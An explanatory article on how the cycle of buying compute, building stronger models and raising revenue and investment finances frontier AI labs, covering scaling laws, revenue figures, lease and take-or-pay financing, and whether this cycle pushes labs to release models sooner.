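# The compute and capital loop at frontier AI labs and its effect on release decisions

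## What the compute and capital loop is

The compute and capital loop is the cycle that finances the companies building the most capable AI models. A company buys computing power and uses it to train a stronger model. Customers pay to use the model, and investors put in money because they expect more customers. The company spends this money on more computing power, and the cycle repeats on a larger scale. People in the industry usually call this a flywheel.

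The loop matters for AI safety because it depends on releasing models. Customers cannot pay for a model until the company lets them use it, so a finished model earns nothing while the company tests it for dangerous behaviour. Whether this leads companies to release sooner than they otherwise would, and whether their investors push them to, are separate questions with rather different evidence.

### The three links

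*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) say the main AI labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI. By their account, the labs mainly sell metered access, where a customer's software queries the model and the customer pays by the volume of text, and subscriptions to applications such as ChatGPT. The labs' largest costs are talented staff and compute.

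The first link runs from compute to capability. A lab has to split its compute between *research compute*, which runs experiments and trains new models, and *serving compute*, also called inference compute, which answers customers' requests. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research compute alone in the first half of 2026, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*. Because the two jobs compete for the same chips, a hit product can slow a lab's research until the lab gets more of them. When an image generator that OpenAI launched in March 2025 went viral, the company took compute away from research to keep up with demand. Gizmodo, in *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling this "sacrificing the future for the present".

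In the second link, capability brings in money through sales and investment. Sales come only after a release, but investment can come years earlier because investors are paying for what they think the lab will eventually be able to sell.

The third link runs from money back to compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). They also have to plan for it years before they need it, as Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, explains in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). So a lab commits to capacity before it knows what the models will earn. Google and Meta mostly own their chips and use many of them for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The loop is looser at these companies because advertising pays for chips whether or not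 a particular model sells. It is also harder to observe because, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, neither company discloses the revenues and profits of its AI research unit.

Two other cycles have similar names. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that "closing the loop" in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, refers to AI systems that build better AI systems. That cycle can run inside a lab without any customers. Critics of the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI use the term "circular investment", which The Decoder describes as Nvidia investing billions in the lab on condition that the lab spends the money on Nvidia hardware. This is supplier financing, one of several ways a lab pays for the third link.

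### Public, restricted and internal release

"Release" covers three things. In a *public release*, any customer can use the model. In a *restricted release*, only partners the lab has chosen can use it. In *internal use*, only the lab's own staff can use it.

Labs have used all three. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system and browser, and offered it only through a limited programme instead of selling it to everyone. OpenAI had tried something in between in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and released the model in stages over the rest of the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* covers both cases.

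Internal use is the easiest to overlook, but it lets a lab benefit from a model it has not released. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's commercial advantages that investors could read, reports that one of the company's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. It also reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays from AI agents for every human workday. An internal model can therefore speed up research and impress investors, but it cannot bring in subscriptions.

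### Where the idea came from

The management writer Jim Collins popularised the flywheel in *Good to Great* (2001). In *The Flywheel Effect*, he asks the reader to imagine pushing a 5,000-pound metal disk thirty feet across. The first full turn takes hours. After enough turns the disk's own weight carries it round, and it makes no sense to ask which push did it. Collins uses the flywheel here to illustrate persistence and doesn't describe a cycle of causes.

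The idea of the flywheel as a cycle came from Amazon, and AI labs use the word in that sense. In *Escape Velocity*, Collins recalls teaching the flywheel idea to Jeff Bezos and some of his executives in the autumn of 2001, during the dot-com bust. They sketched their own version, in which lower prices brought more customers, and more customers attracted outside sellers who paid Amazon commission. The extra volume got more out of fixed costs such as warehouses and servers, which let Amazon lower prices again.

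OpenAI's founders planned in late 2015 to raise $100 million for a non-profit. By early 2017, by OpenAI's own account, they had worked out that artificial general intelligence would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars. OpenAI gave that account in response to Elon Musk, a co-founder who had fallen out with the company, so it had an interest in making the turn to outside capital look unavoidable. But it had given much the same reason earlier. When OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit arm, it said that it would have to invest billions in cloud compute, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. OpenAI was also at a competitive disadvantage because, as Fortune (2019) explained that July, it had to pay market rates for server time, while rival labs inside large technology companies did not.

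In 2019 the loop lacked sales revenue, because OpenAI was concentrating on research and had deliberately put off commercial products. Investors paid for its compute because of its research and the prospect of a return, which OpenAI capped at 100 times the investment for first-round investors. Microsoft said in July that it would invest $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told a conference in October that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised".

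Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, took the idea further. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch deck for investors, and AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarized it. Anthropic wanted to raise $5 billion over two years and spend $1 billion of it on a model ten times more powerful than any then available. According to the deck, the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles."

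That is a much stronger claim than the plain loop, in which every lab that sells well can buy more compute. In the deck's version, the leader's growth eventually shuts the others out, so a few months' delay at the wrong moment would be very damaging. The claim is also a sales pitch, and so far the lead has changed repeatedly. In May 2026, Epoch AI described Anthropic as catching up with OpenAI in revenue and funding, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic then lost ground to OpenAI and others in the third quarter. But the deck's prediction was about the model generations after 2026, so it could still come true.

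OpenAI adopted the word "flywheel" in late 2025. It released a video in which Brockman pleaded for more compute, then a graphic titled "OpenAI's Compute Flywheel", in which more compute led to better products and better products led to more revenue. Friar (2026) gave the fullest statement of the loop a few weeks later in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. She wrote that compute makes research and large gains in model capability possible, and that stronger models lead to better products that more people use. "Adoption drives revenue," she continued, "and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation." She added that OpenAI's compute and revenue had each roughly tripled every year since 2023, and that the company would have grown faster with more compute.

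The Decoder noted that OpenAI was in the middle of a huge funding round at the time and had investors to convince. A more specific reason for caution is that revenue was paying for only part of the cycle. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, about six times the annual rate of revenue that Friar had reported for 2025. By July she listed private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of funds. The labs also disagree about how aggressively to spend. Brockman treats the data-centre programme as central to how OpenAI will win, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mocked the spending as "YOLOing", slang for living as if there were no tomorrow.

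### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who worry about the loop tend to conflate the claim that it gives labs a reason to release sooner with the claim that investors directly press them to.

The first claim is about *indirect pressure*, where managers release a model sooner because they expect investors, rivals or the share price to punish delay, even though nobody has asked them to. They can see that an unreleased model brings in no sales while compute bills keep arriving, that rivals are launching, and that another funding round is coming. After Google's Gemini 3 drew wide praise in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and OpenAI pushed out a new model to make up lost ground. Gizmodo's account attributes this to Google's launch and doesn't mention investors. *Two Anthropics* reports that Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic struggles to balance its safety mission against commercial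 pressure. This is also an admission of indirect pressure, though it doesn't concern a particular investor or launch.

*Direct investor pressure* is narrower. It means an investor asked for a particular release decision, or made funding conditional on one. A claim of this kind should identify the investor, the date and the model.

Either claim can be true without the other. An investor may demand a launch and get nowhere. A lab may also hurry when no shareholder is in a position to give it orders. At least 100 venture capital firms have backed Anthropic, and Garfinkle found none that appeared to own more than 5 per cent. Hardly any of them could dictate a launch date alone, but a late model could disappoint all of them at once. (Amazon and Google, which both invest in Anthropic and sell it compute, have more leverage than a typical venture firm.)

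The first claim also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form, that the loop gives labs a reason to hurry, follows almost directly from how the loop works. It is much harder to establish the strong form, that labs have released models earlier because of the loop, since their managers also have other reasons to hurry and some good reasons to wait.

### Grades of evidence

The evidence on both claims varies a great deal in quality. The table runs from the strongest kind to the weakest.

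| Grade | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented instruction or contract term | That someone asked for a course of action, or bound the lab to it | The agreements that OpenAI's investors signed in 2019 |
| Statement under legal liability | What a company will assert when buyers of its shares can sue over a material falsehood | Anthropic's prospectus |
| Testimony | What a named person will say under oath | Brockman on OpenAI's spending on compute |
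| Anonymous reporting | What insiders or leaked papers reveal, when outsiders cannot fully check it | The 2023 Anthropic deck |
| Correlation | That two things moved together | OpenAI's compute and revenue, both tripling yearly |
| Inference from incentives | What a sensible manager would feel tempted to do | A lab with large bills will want to launch |

A high grade does not indicate which way the evidence points. The 2019 agreements are contract terms, and they favour caution, because every investor accepted that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, the founding statement of its mission, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. OpenAI has since given up the capped-profit structure that those agreements were part of. In a prospectus, lawyers list every risk they can think of, and Mowshowitz describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate, so a warning about commercial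 pressure would show little more than that Anthropic had foreseen it.

Weaker evidence becomes much more credible when it agrees with stronger evidence. Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Press reports had put that year's cloud bill at $16 billion, as Epoch AI notes. Company essays, slides and pitches are harder to grade. They are good evidence of what a lab wants investors to believe, and deserve more trust when the lab admits something awkward, as Brockman did about taking compute from research.

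Direct pressure ought to leave a record in a term sheet or board minutes, though an investor can also ask for an earlier launch by phone. A lack of documents is therefore some evidence against the second claim, but hardly any against the first, which doesn't require anyone to ask.

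## How compute becomes capability and capability becomes money

### From chips to a stronger model

Labs buy compute with some confidence because its effect on a model is fairly predictable. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted the next word. The error fell smoothly as they added compute, and each tenfold increase cut it by roughly the same percentage. Researchers call regularities like this *scaling laws*. A lab can use them to train a few small models, extrapolate from the results, and estimate how good a much larger model will be before paying for it.

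Two years later a DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann showed that labs had been spending their compute badly, on models that were too big and had seen too little text. The team's own model, Chinchilla, beat one four times its size that had used the same amount of compute. Chinchilla is still the basic account of how data and compute reduce prediction error, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on whether AI's contribution to AI research could make progress feed on itself. They add that labs have published little about how reinforcement learning scales. (In that stage of training, a model learns from whether its attempts at a task succeed.)

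Customers don't pay for next-word prediction, but broader measures of ability also rise steadily with compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts the results of many tests on a single scale. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate from Epoch's data works out to about 15 index points for every tenfold increase in training compute. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. The estimate may include some gains that came from better methods rather than compute, because it compares different models and bigger models tend to be newer.

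If every 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last 15, a lab that wants to improve at a steady pace has to keep multiplying its compute, which is the basic reason the loop needs so much money. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a gain known as *algorithmic efficiency*. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of this improvement, which range from about threefold a year for the main stage of training to tenfold a year for everything a lab does to improve a model. They also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At a threefold annual improvement, a rival can reproduce this year's model next year with a third of the compute, so a lab that gained its lead by buying compute has to keep buying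 it to stay ahead.

Compute still matters. One study found that algorithmic progress has been faster for very large models than for small ones, at about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. Many of the new methods may help only at large scale. If so, a lab that stopped adding compute would also gain less from its researchers' ideas.

OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and training compute in 2024 on the final training runs of its models and the other 90 per cent on experiments, according to an estimate quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. The final training run of a model awaiting release therefore accounts for a small part of the compute used to develop it, and the lab can continue experiments for its successor in the meantime. Labs also now use research compute to run AI agents that write their code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that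 the share of its research compute used for this had grown a hundredfold in six months.

There is a long lag between ordering chips and having a stronger model. Labs commit to capacity years ahead, and the chips take time to install once they arrive. The cloud company CoreWeave put installation at about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year, but Epoch AI allows one or two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first useful work. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running if the lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. Once the chips are installed, labs spend months on experiments, training and testing. A lab can shorten the wait by renting an existing data centre, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it took over a whole site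 from its rival xAI.

Because of this lag, revenue from a model released in spring can't pay for the chips that train the model due in summer. The lab ordered those chips long before, based on a forecast. Delaying the spring release by a few weeks should therefore do little direct harm to the next model. It could do more harm to later models if it lowers the forecasts that the lab and its investors use to decide how many chips to order.

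### How strong is the loop?

Cunningham and colleagues supply a method for measuring feedback loops, which starts from elasticities. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one thing that a 1 per cent change in another causes, with everything else held fixed. If 1 per cent more compute gives 0.5 per cent more capability, the elasticity of capability with respect to compute is 0.5. (In symbols, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂ log Y / ∂ log X.) The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it:

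loop strength = (compute → capability) × (capability → money) × (money → new compute)

The elasticities in this table are invented, to show how the method works.

| | Weaker loop | Stronger loop |
|---|---|---|
| Compute → capability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capability → money | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Money → new compute | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Loop strength | 0.54 | 1.125 |
| Effect of 10% more compute on yearly purchases of compute | +5.4% | about +11% |

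In the weaker loop, a lab with 10 per cent more compute gets 5 per cent more capability, which brings in 6 per cent more money, which buys 5.4 per cent more new compute each year. Because its purchases have grown by less than its stock of compute, the stock's growth rate falls. The lab still expands, but it needs other funding to keep up the pace. In the stronger loop, purchases grow faster than the stock, and expansion speeds up by itself. The dividing line is a loop strength of one, and the paper calls growth above it *self-sustaining acceleration*.

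Since the elasticities multiply, weakness at one point weakens the whole loop. Suppose that in the weaker loop 0.8 of the 1.2 comes from sales and 0.4 from investors. If the lab holds back its new model, the extra sales disappear and only the 0.4 remains. Loop strength drops from 0.54 to 0.18 for as long as the delay lasts, even if the unreleased model impresses investors just as much. Sales of older models continue, and so does the spending the lab has already arranged. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that if compute keeps mattering, even minor obstacles to deployment will slow revenue growth and further scaling.

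They put numbers on only one loop, the one inside AI research, where better models help researchers find better algorithms, which make better models. This loop doesn't need customers. The calculation has three ingredients:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the authors set the return on research effort at 1.
- The elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, the same figure that gives 15 index points for a tenfold increase in compute.
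- For the product to exceed one, each extra index point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

To see how close labs are to self-sustaining feedback in AI research, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain comes to about 9 per cent a point. On this evidence the feedback was not self-sustaining, because that would take 15 per cent a point, and the paper describes the engineers' estimate as very likely too high.

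The calculation is rough, as they acknowledge. They say they have almost no evidence on how research productivity responds to capability, and they think the response is getting stronger, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The money loop could also make up the shortfall. In the authors' fuller model, the feedback effects add together, and acceleration begins when their sum passes one. Multiplying 9 per cent by 6.5 gives the research loop a strength of a little under 0.6, so money would have to contribute a little over 0.4 through purchases of data and of compute for training, experiments and research agents. Whether it does is unknown, because the calculation requires five more elasticities, including the effect of capability on revenue, which the authors leave for future work. They expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop,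 but consider it self-evident that individual AI firms are already turning better models into bigger budgets.

### Sales, and what OpenAI's two curves show

The best-known evidence that compute turns into sales comes from figures Friar published in January 2026. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. (Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year.) Friar concluded that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute".

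Epoch AI has converted the same capacity into chips, which makes the fit look less neat.

| End of year | Gigawatts | H100 equivalents | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | about 100,000 | $2bn | $10bn | $20,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | about 400,000 | $6bn | $10bn | $15,000 |
| 2025 | about 1.9 | about 1.7 million | over $20bn | about $10.5bn | about $12,000 |

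Whether OpenAI's revenue tracks its compute depends on how compute is measured. Revenue per gigawatt barely changed. But newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so computing power grew about 17-fold while revenue grew tenfold, and revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40 per cent.

Even a perfect correlation between compute and revenue would not show which was driving the other. Friar argues that compute came first, because OpenAI had customers waiting and each new data centre let it serve more of them. This is plausible, since OpenAI ran short of capacity in 2025 when its image generator went viral. Epoch AI also reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which suggests that demand exceeded supply.

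The causation could also run the other way, with OpenAI ordering compute because it expected sales. Friar's essay supports this reading, since she writes that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", which means that signs of revenue lead to compute. Both curves could also depend on something else, such as investors' willingness to fund data centres and the free products that bring in future subscribers. The world's stock of AI chips also roughly tripled in 2025, so it would fit OpenAI's revenue for that year about as closely as OpenAI's own compute does. Three annual observations can't separate these explanations. A better test would be a change in compute unrelated to demand, such as a data centre that opened six months late because of a problem with its power supply. If sales then slowed, compute had been limiting them.

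Comparing labs gives only limited evidence of how compute relates to revenue. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, according to an internal OpenAI estimate cited by Epoch AI. That was roughly 70 per cent of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's revenue run rate of $9 billion was less than half of OpenAI's. Anthropic's run rate had been about $87 million in January 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital, and it reached $47 billion by late May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. It was $1.16 billion in the same period a year earlier.

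Compute alone can't explain growth like that. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) examines what Anthropic calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar of compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it was earning $2.08, on revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. The ratio may leave out some of what Anthropic spends on compute. Garfinkle's figure for its research compute in the first half, $9.7 billion, is larger than the entire compute and infrastructure expense in the filing, so the two must use different definitions. Anthropic may have tripled its revenue per dollar of compute in two quarters by releasing models that customers valued more, raising prices, or filling idle capacity.

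xAI is the opposite case. It had the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI had a year before, and it then leased an entire data centre to Anthropic. That does bring in money, but as rent, with no need for xAI to have a model that people want.

The third quarter of 2026 gives some support to the idea that sales follow model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second quarter. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. He says users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and a possible summer lull. OpenAI's growth picked up in the same quarter, with revenue rising by nearly 50 per cent to $10 billion. The Information's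 *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes this to demand for OpenAI's newer models and its products for businesses.

The two accounts agree, but the growth rates they explain are almost the same. Anthropic's quarter looks weak only compared with its own extraordinary spring, and it still added more revenue in dollars than OpenAI did. Good models also don't keep revenue climbing indefinitely. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its projections. Missing a projection is more serious for a lab that orders compute years in advance than it would be for most software companies.

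### Investor belief

For a single lab, Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring how much a better model adds to its whole budget, through revenue or fundraising. They observe that current revenue doesn't cover lab budgets, which depend largely on what investors expect.

OpenAI fits this description well. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to audited accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, verified by the Financial Times and summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The revenue figure is much lower than Friar's "$20B+" because hers was a run rate and OpenAI had grown quickly during the year. Investors and lenders had to cover the shortfall, and they were still covering it in late 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company "remains far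 off from profitability".

The observation about investor expectations holds for Anthropic's planned growth, but no longer for its running costs. Its operations produced $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, by Tully's account, so customers were covering the day-to-day bills. Anthropic had also spent little of its investors' money before it went public in November. Mowshowitz puts the total raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still in hand. But it still raised $65 billion from investors in May, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion. Together, these sums are about 37 times the cash its operations produced in those six months.

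Investors are paying for revenue they expect years from now. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, roughly 22 times its annualised revenue according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. PitchBook (2026), an investor-data firm, calculated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify that price. This is seven to ten times its run rate at the time. Most of that revenue would have to come from models that Anthropic hadn't yet built.

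When so much of a lab's valuation depends on the future, anything that changes the forecast can change how much money the lab can raise. This could be a successful release, a sales figure, or a research result from a model that customers have never seen.

Share prices ought to show which of these matters to investors, but there is little evidence. In the most famous case, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023. Reuters reported that the fall followed a promotional clip in which Google's new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about a space telescope, and a company event that failed to impress. This is at least as good an example of investors punishing a rushed demonstration as of investors punishing a lab for falling behind, though people often cite it as proof of the second. Bard wasn't open to the public until the following month, so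 investors were reacting to an announcement rather than a release.

When Anthropic's third-quarter revenue became known in October 2026, before its shares were trading, the company's value implied by prediction markets fell by only about 4 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small because people already knew that Anthropic's models had been through a weak period. If he's right, the implied value reflected the quality of the models before the revenue was known.

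The other example is harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18 on 3 December, as investors weighed the technology industry's push for quantum-resistant cryptography and US agencies' assessment that recent AI advances posed no immediate threat to current systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Because the announcement came after the record, the record is poor evidence that investors were rewarding Anthropic for models it hadn't released. The shares had also been trading for only about two weeks, and some cybersecurity stocks rose on the same day, so the rise may have had little to do with Anthropic's own models.

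An *event study* would be more informative than any of these anecdotes. It compares a share's price movements around many announcements with what the wider market's movements would predict, so one unusual day has little effect on the result. Google is a poor subject because most of its earnings come from advertising. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax would be better, because they are Chinese labs that mostly sell their models, and their shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026. Even with these labs, traders often guess that a launch is coming, and the price can rise weeks beforehand.

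### Does the money require a public release?

A lab can raise money without releasing a product, at least up to a point. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024, and the company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In September 2024, Reuters reported that it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that it had raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Its investors were paying for the founders' reputation and for a result that might be years away.

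Three billion dollars is a lot for a company with no product, but it would cover only about three weeks of OpenAI's expected 2026 compute spending of $50 billion. Sutskever's reputation also came partly from OpenAI, which had released its models. Funding rounds in the tens of billions have gone to labs with customers, or to labs inside companies that already had other businesses. Investors may insist on sales before investing that much, or the labs with the strongest researchers may have happened to start selling early. The funding record doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

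Sales also help persuade investors. OpenAI told investors its third-quarter revenue before the public heard about it. It says wider adoption brings revenue, feedback from real use and a clearer view of demand. An unreleased model may impress investors, but the lab can't show them that customers will pay for it, or how much.

Selling to chosen partners gives part of that answer, which is one reason a restricted release, like Anthropic's of Claude Mythos Preview, hurts a lab less than complete silence. But sales to a few dozen partners can't show whether millions of people will subscribe, and a lab needs that forecast to decide how many data centres to order.

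## How money becomes compute and what labs owe for it

Few labs can pay cash for all the compute they order. They sell shares, borrow, or promise years of rent so that other companies can borrow against that promise and build. These methods can pay for identical chips, but they leave the lab with different bills if it loses customers or has to delay a new model.

| Way of paying | Who puts up the money | Who loses if demand falls | What the lab owes if it releases nothing |
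|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nothing |
| Supplier investment | Cloud companies and chipmakers | The supplier, which may also lose a customer | Nothing on shares, repayment on loans; it may also forfeit later instalments |
| Take-or-pay cloud contract | The cloud company, which provides the capacity | The lab, then the cloud company if the lab can't pay | The agreed minimum |
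| Chip lease through a separate vehicle | Banks and credit funds that lend to the vehicle | The lab, then the lenders if the lab can't pay | The full rent |
| Lease debt with a supplier's guarantee | The same kinds of lender | The lab, then the supplier and any lenders outside the guarantee | The full rent |

### Shares, suppliers' money and minimum payments

Selling shares leaves a lab with the most freedom. Shareholders risk losing their whole investment and can't demand it back, so the lab owes them nothing in a quarter when it releases no model. Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing in November 2026 came with another $26 billion from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

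Suppliers' money can come with conditions. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the contracts Anthropic published with its prospectus. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding has milestones measured in compute capacity. If a late model made Anthropic miss a revenue target, it could lose some of Google's funding as well as the sales. Outsiders can't tell how likely that is, because Anthropic blacked out the targets.

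Access to chips can carry a similar condition. Broadcom, a chip company that works with Google on its TPU AI chips, said in an April 2026 filing that Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* adds that Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on its continued commercial performance. Because these terms are written, they are strong evidence that suppliers reward revenue, but they leave Anthropic to decide which models to sell and when.

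A *take-or-pay commitment* is stricter, because the lab pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimums: $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal only for Microsoft's breach or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered. Spread evenly over each contract's term, the minimums total about $34 billion a year.

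Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, which owns xAI, looks looser. Under the version SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

The longest commitments are for power. Some of Anthropic's power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years, with take-or-pay terms and no cap on the fuel costs it must cover (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its leases on Broadcom equipment last five years. Anthropic will therefore still owe money for some sites long after the chips it first ordered for them are obsolete.

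### A Broadcom-backed lease, step by step

In 2026 Anthropic arranged to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, worth about $35 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how it did this without buying them:

1. Anthropic committed to lease the systems for five years.
2. A new company, AI XPV Platform, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages.
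3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks of chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, so the debt grows roughly in line with the equipment.
4. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the debt.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers part of whatever the lenders are still owed.

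A company that exists only for one transaction like this is called a *special-purpose vehicle*. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* notes that the debt sits on the vehicle's books rather than Anthropic's.

Some lenders take more risk than others. Senior lenders supply $30 billion, are repaid first, and benefit from Broadcom's guarantee. Most of their notes pay 5.75 per cent interest. Junior lenders supply the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee and receive 8.5 per cent.

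Broadcom's guarantee is capped at $29 billion. The example below shows how much each party would lose if Anthropic defaulted with the entire $34.5 billion outstanding. It excludes interest and legal costs, and the sale prices are invented.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | nothing | nothing | $2.5bn |
| $15bn | $15bn | nothing | $4.5bn |
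| nothing | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

A real default would probably be less harsh than this, because Anthropic starts paying off early racks while later ones are still arriving. A pause in releases wouldn't trigger these losses if Anthropic kept paying the rent, but it wouldn't reduce the rent either. The guarantee protects lenders and makes the borrowing cheaper. The gap of 2.75 percentage points between the two interest rates would be worth $660 million a year on the $24 billion of notes that pay 5.75 per cent. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the guarantee's value, because the holders of those notes are also repaid first.

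Broadcom has since repeated the arrangement on a larger scale. *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (Broadcom, 2026) describes a second vehicle that will lease equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Broadcom is again supporting an amount equal to the senior part of the debt.

Under a separate agreement, Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the quarterly fees on equipment that Anthropic leases from it. Broadcom accepts notes in place of rent, so Anthropic never receives the loan as cash. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt, at 9 per cent a year normally and 13 per cent during a breach, according to Rijo. Anthropic gets more time to earn the rent but owes more later. If demand collapsed, Broadcom could be left with bad loans and unwanted equipment.

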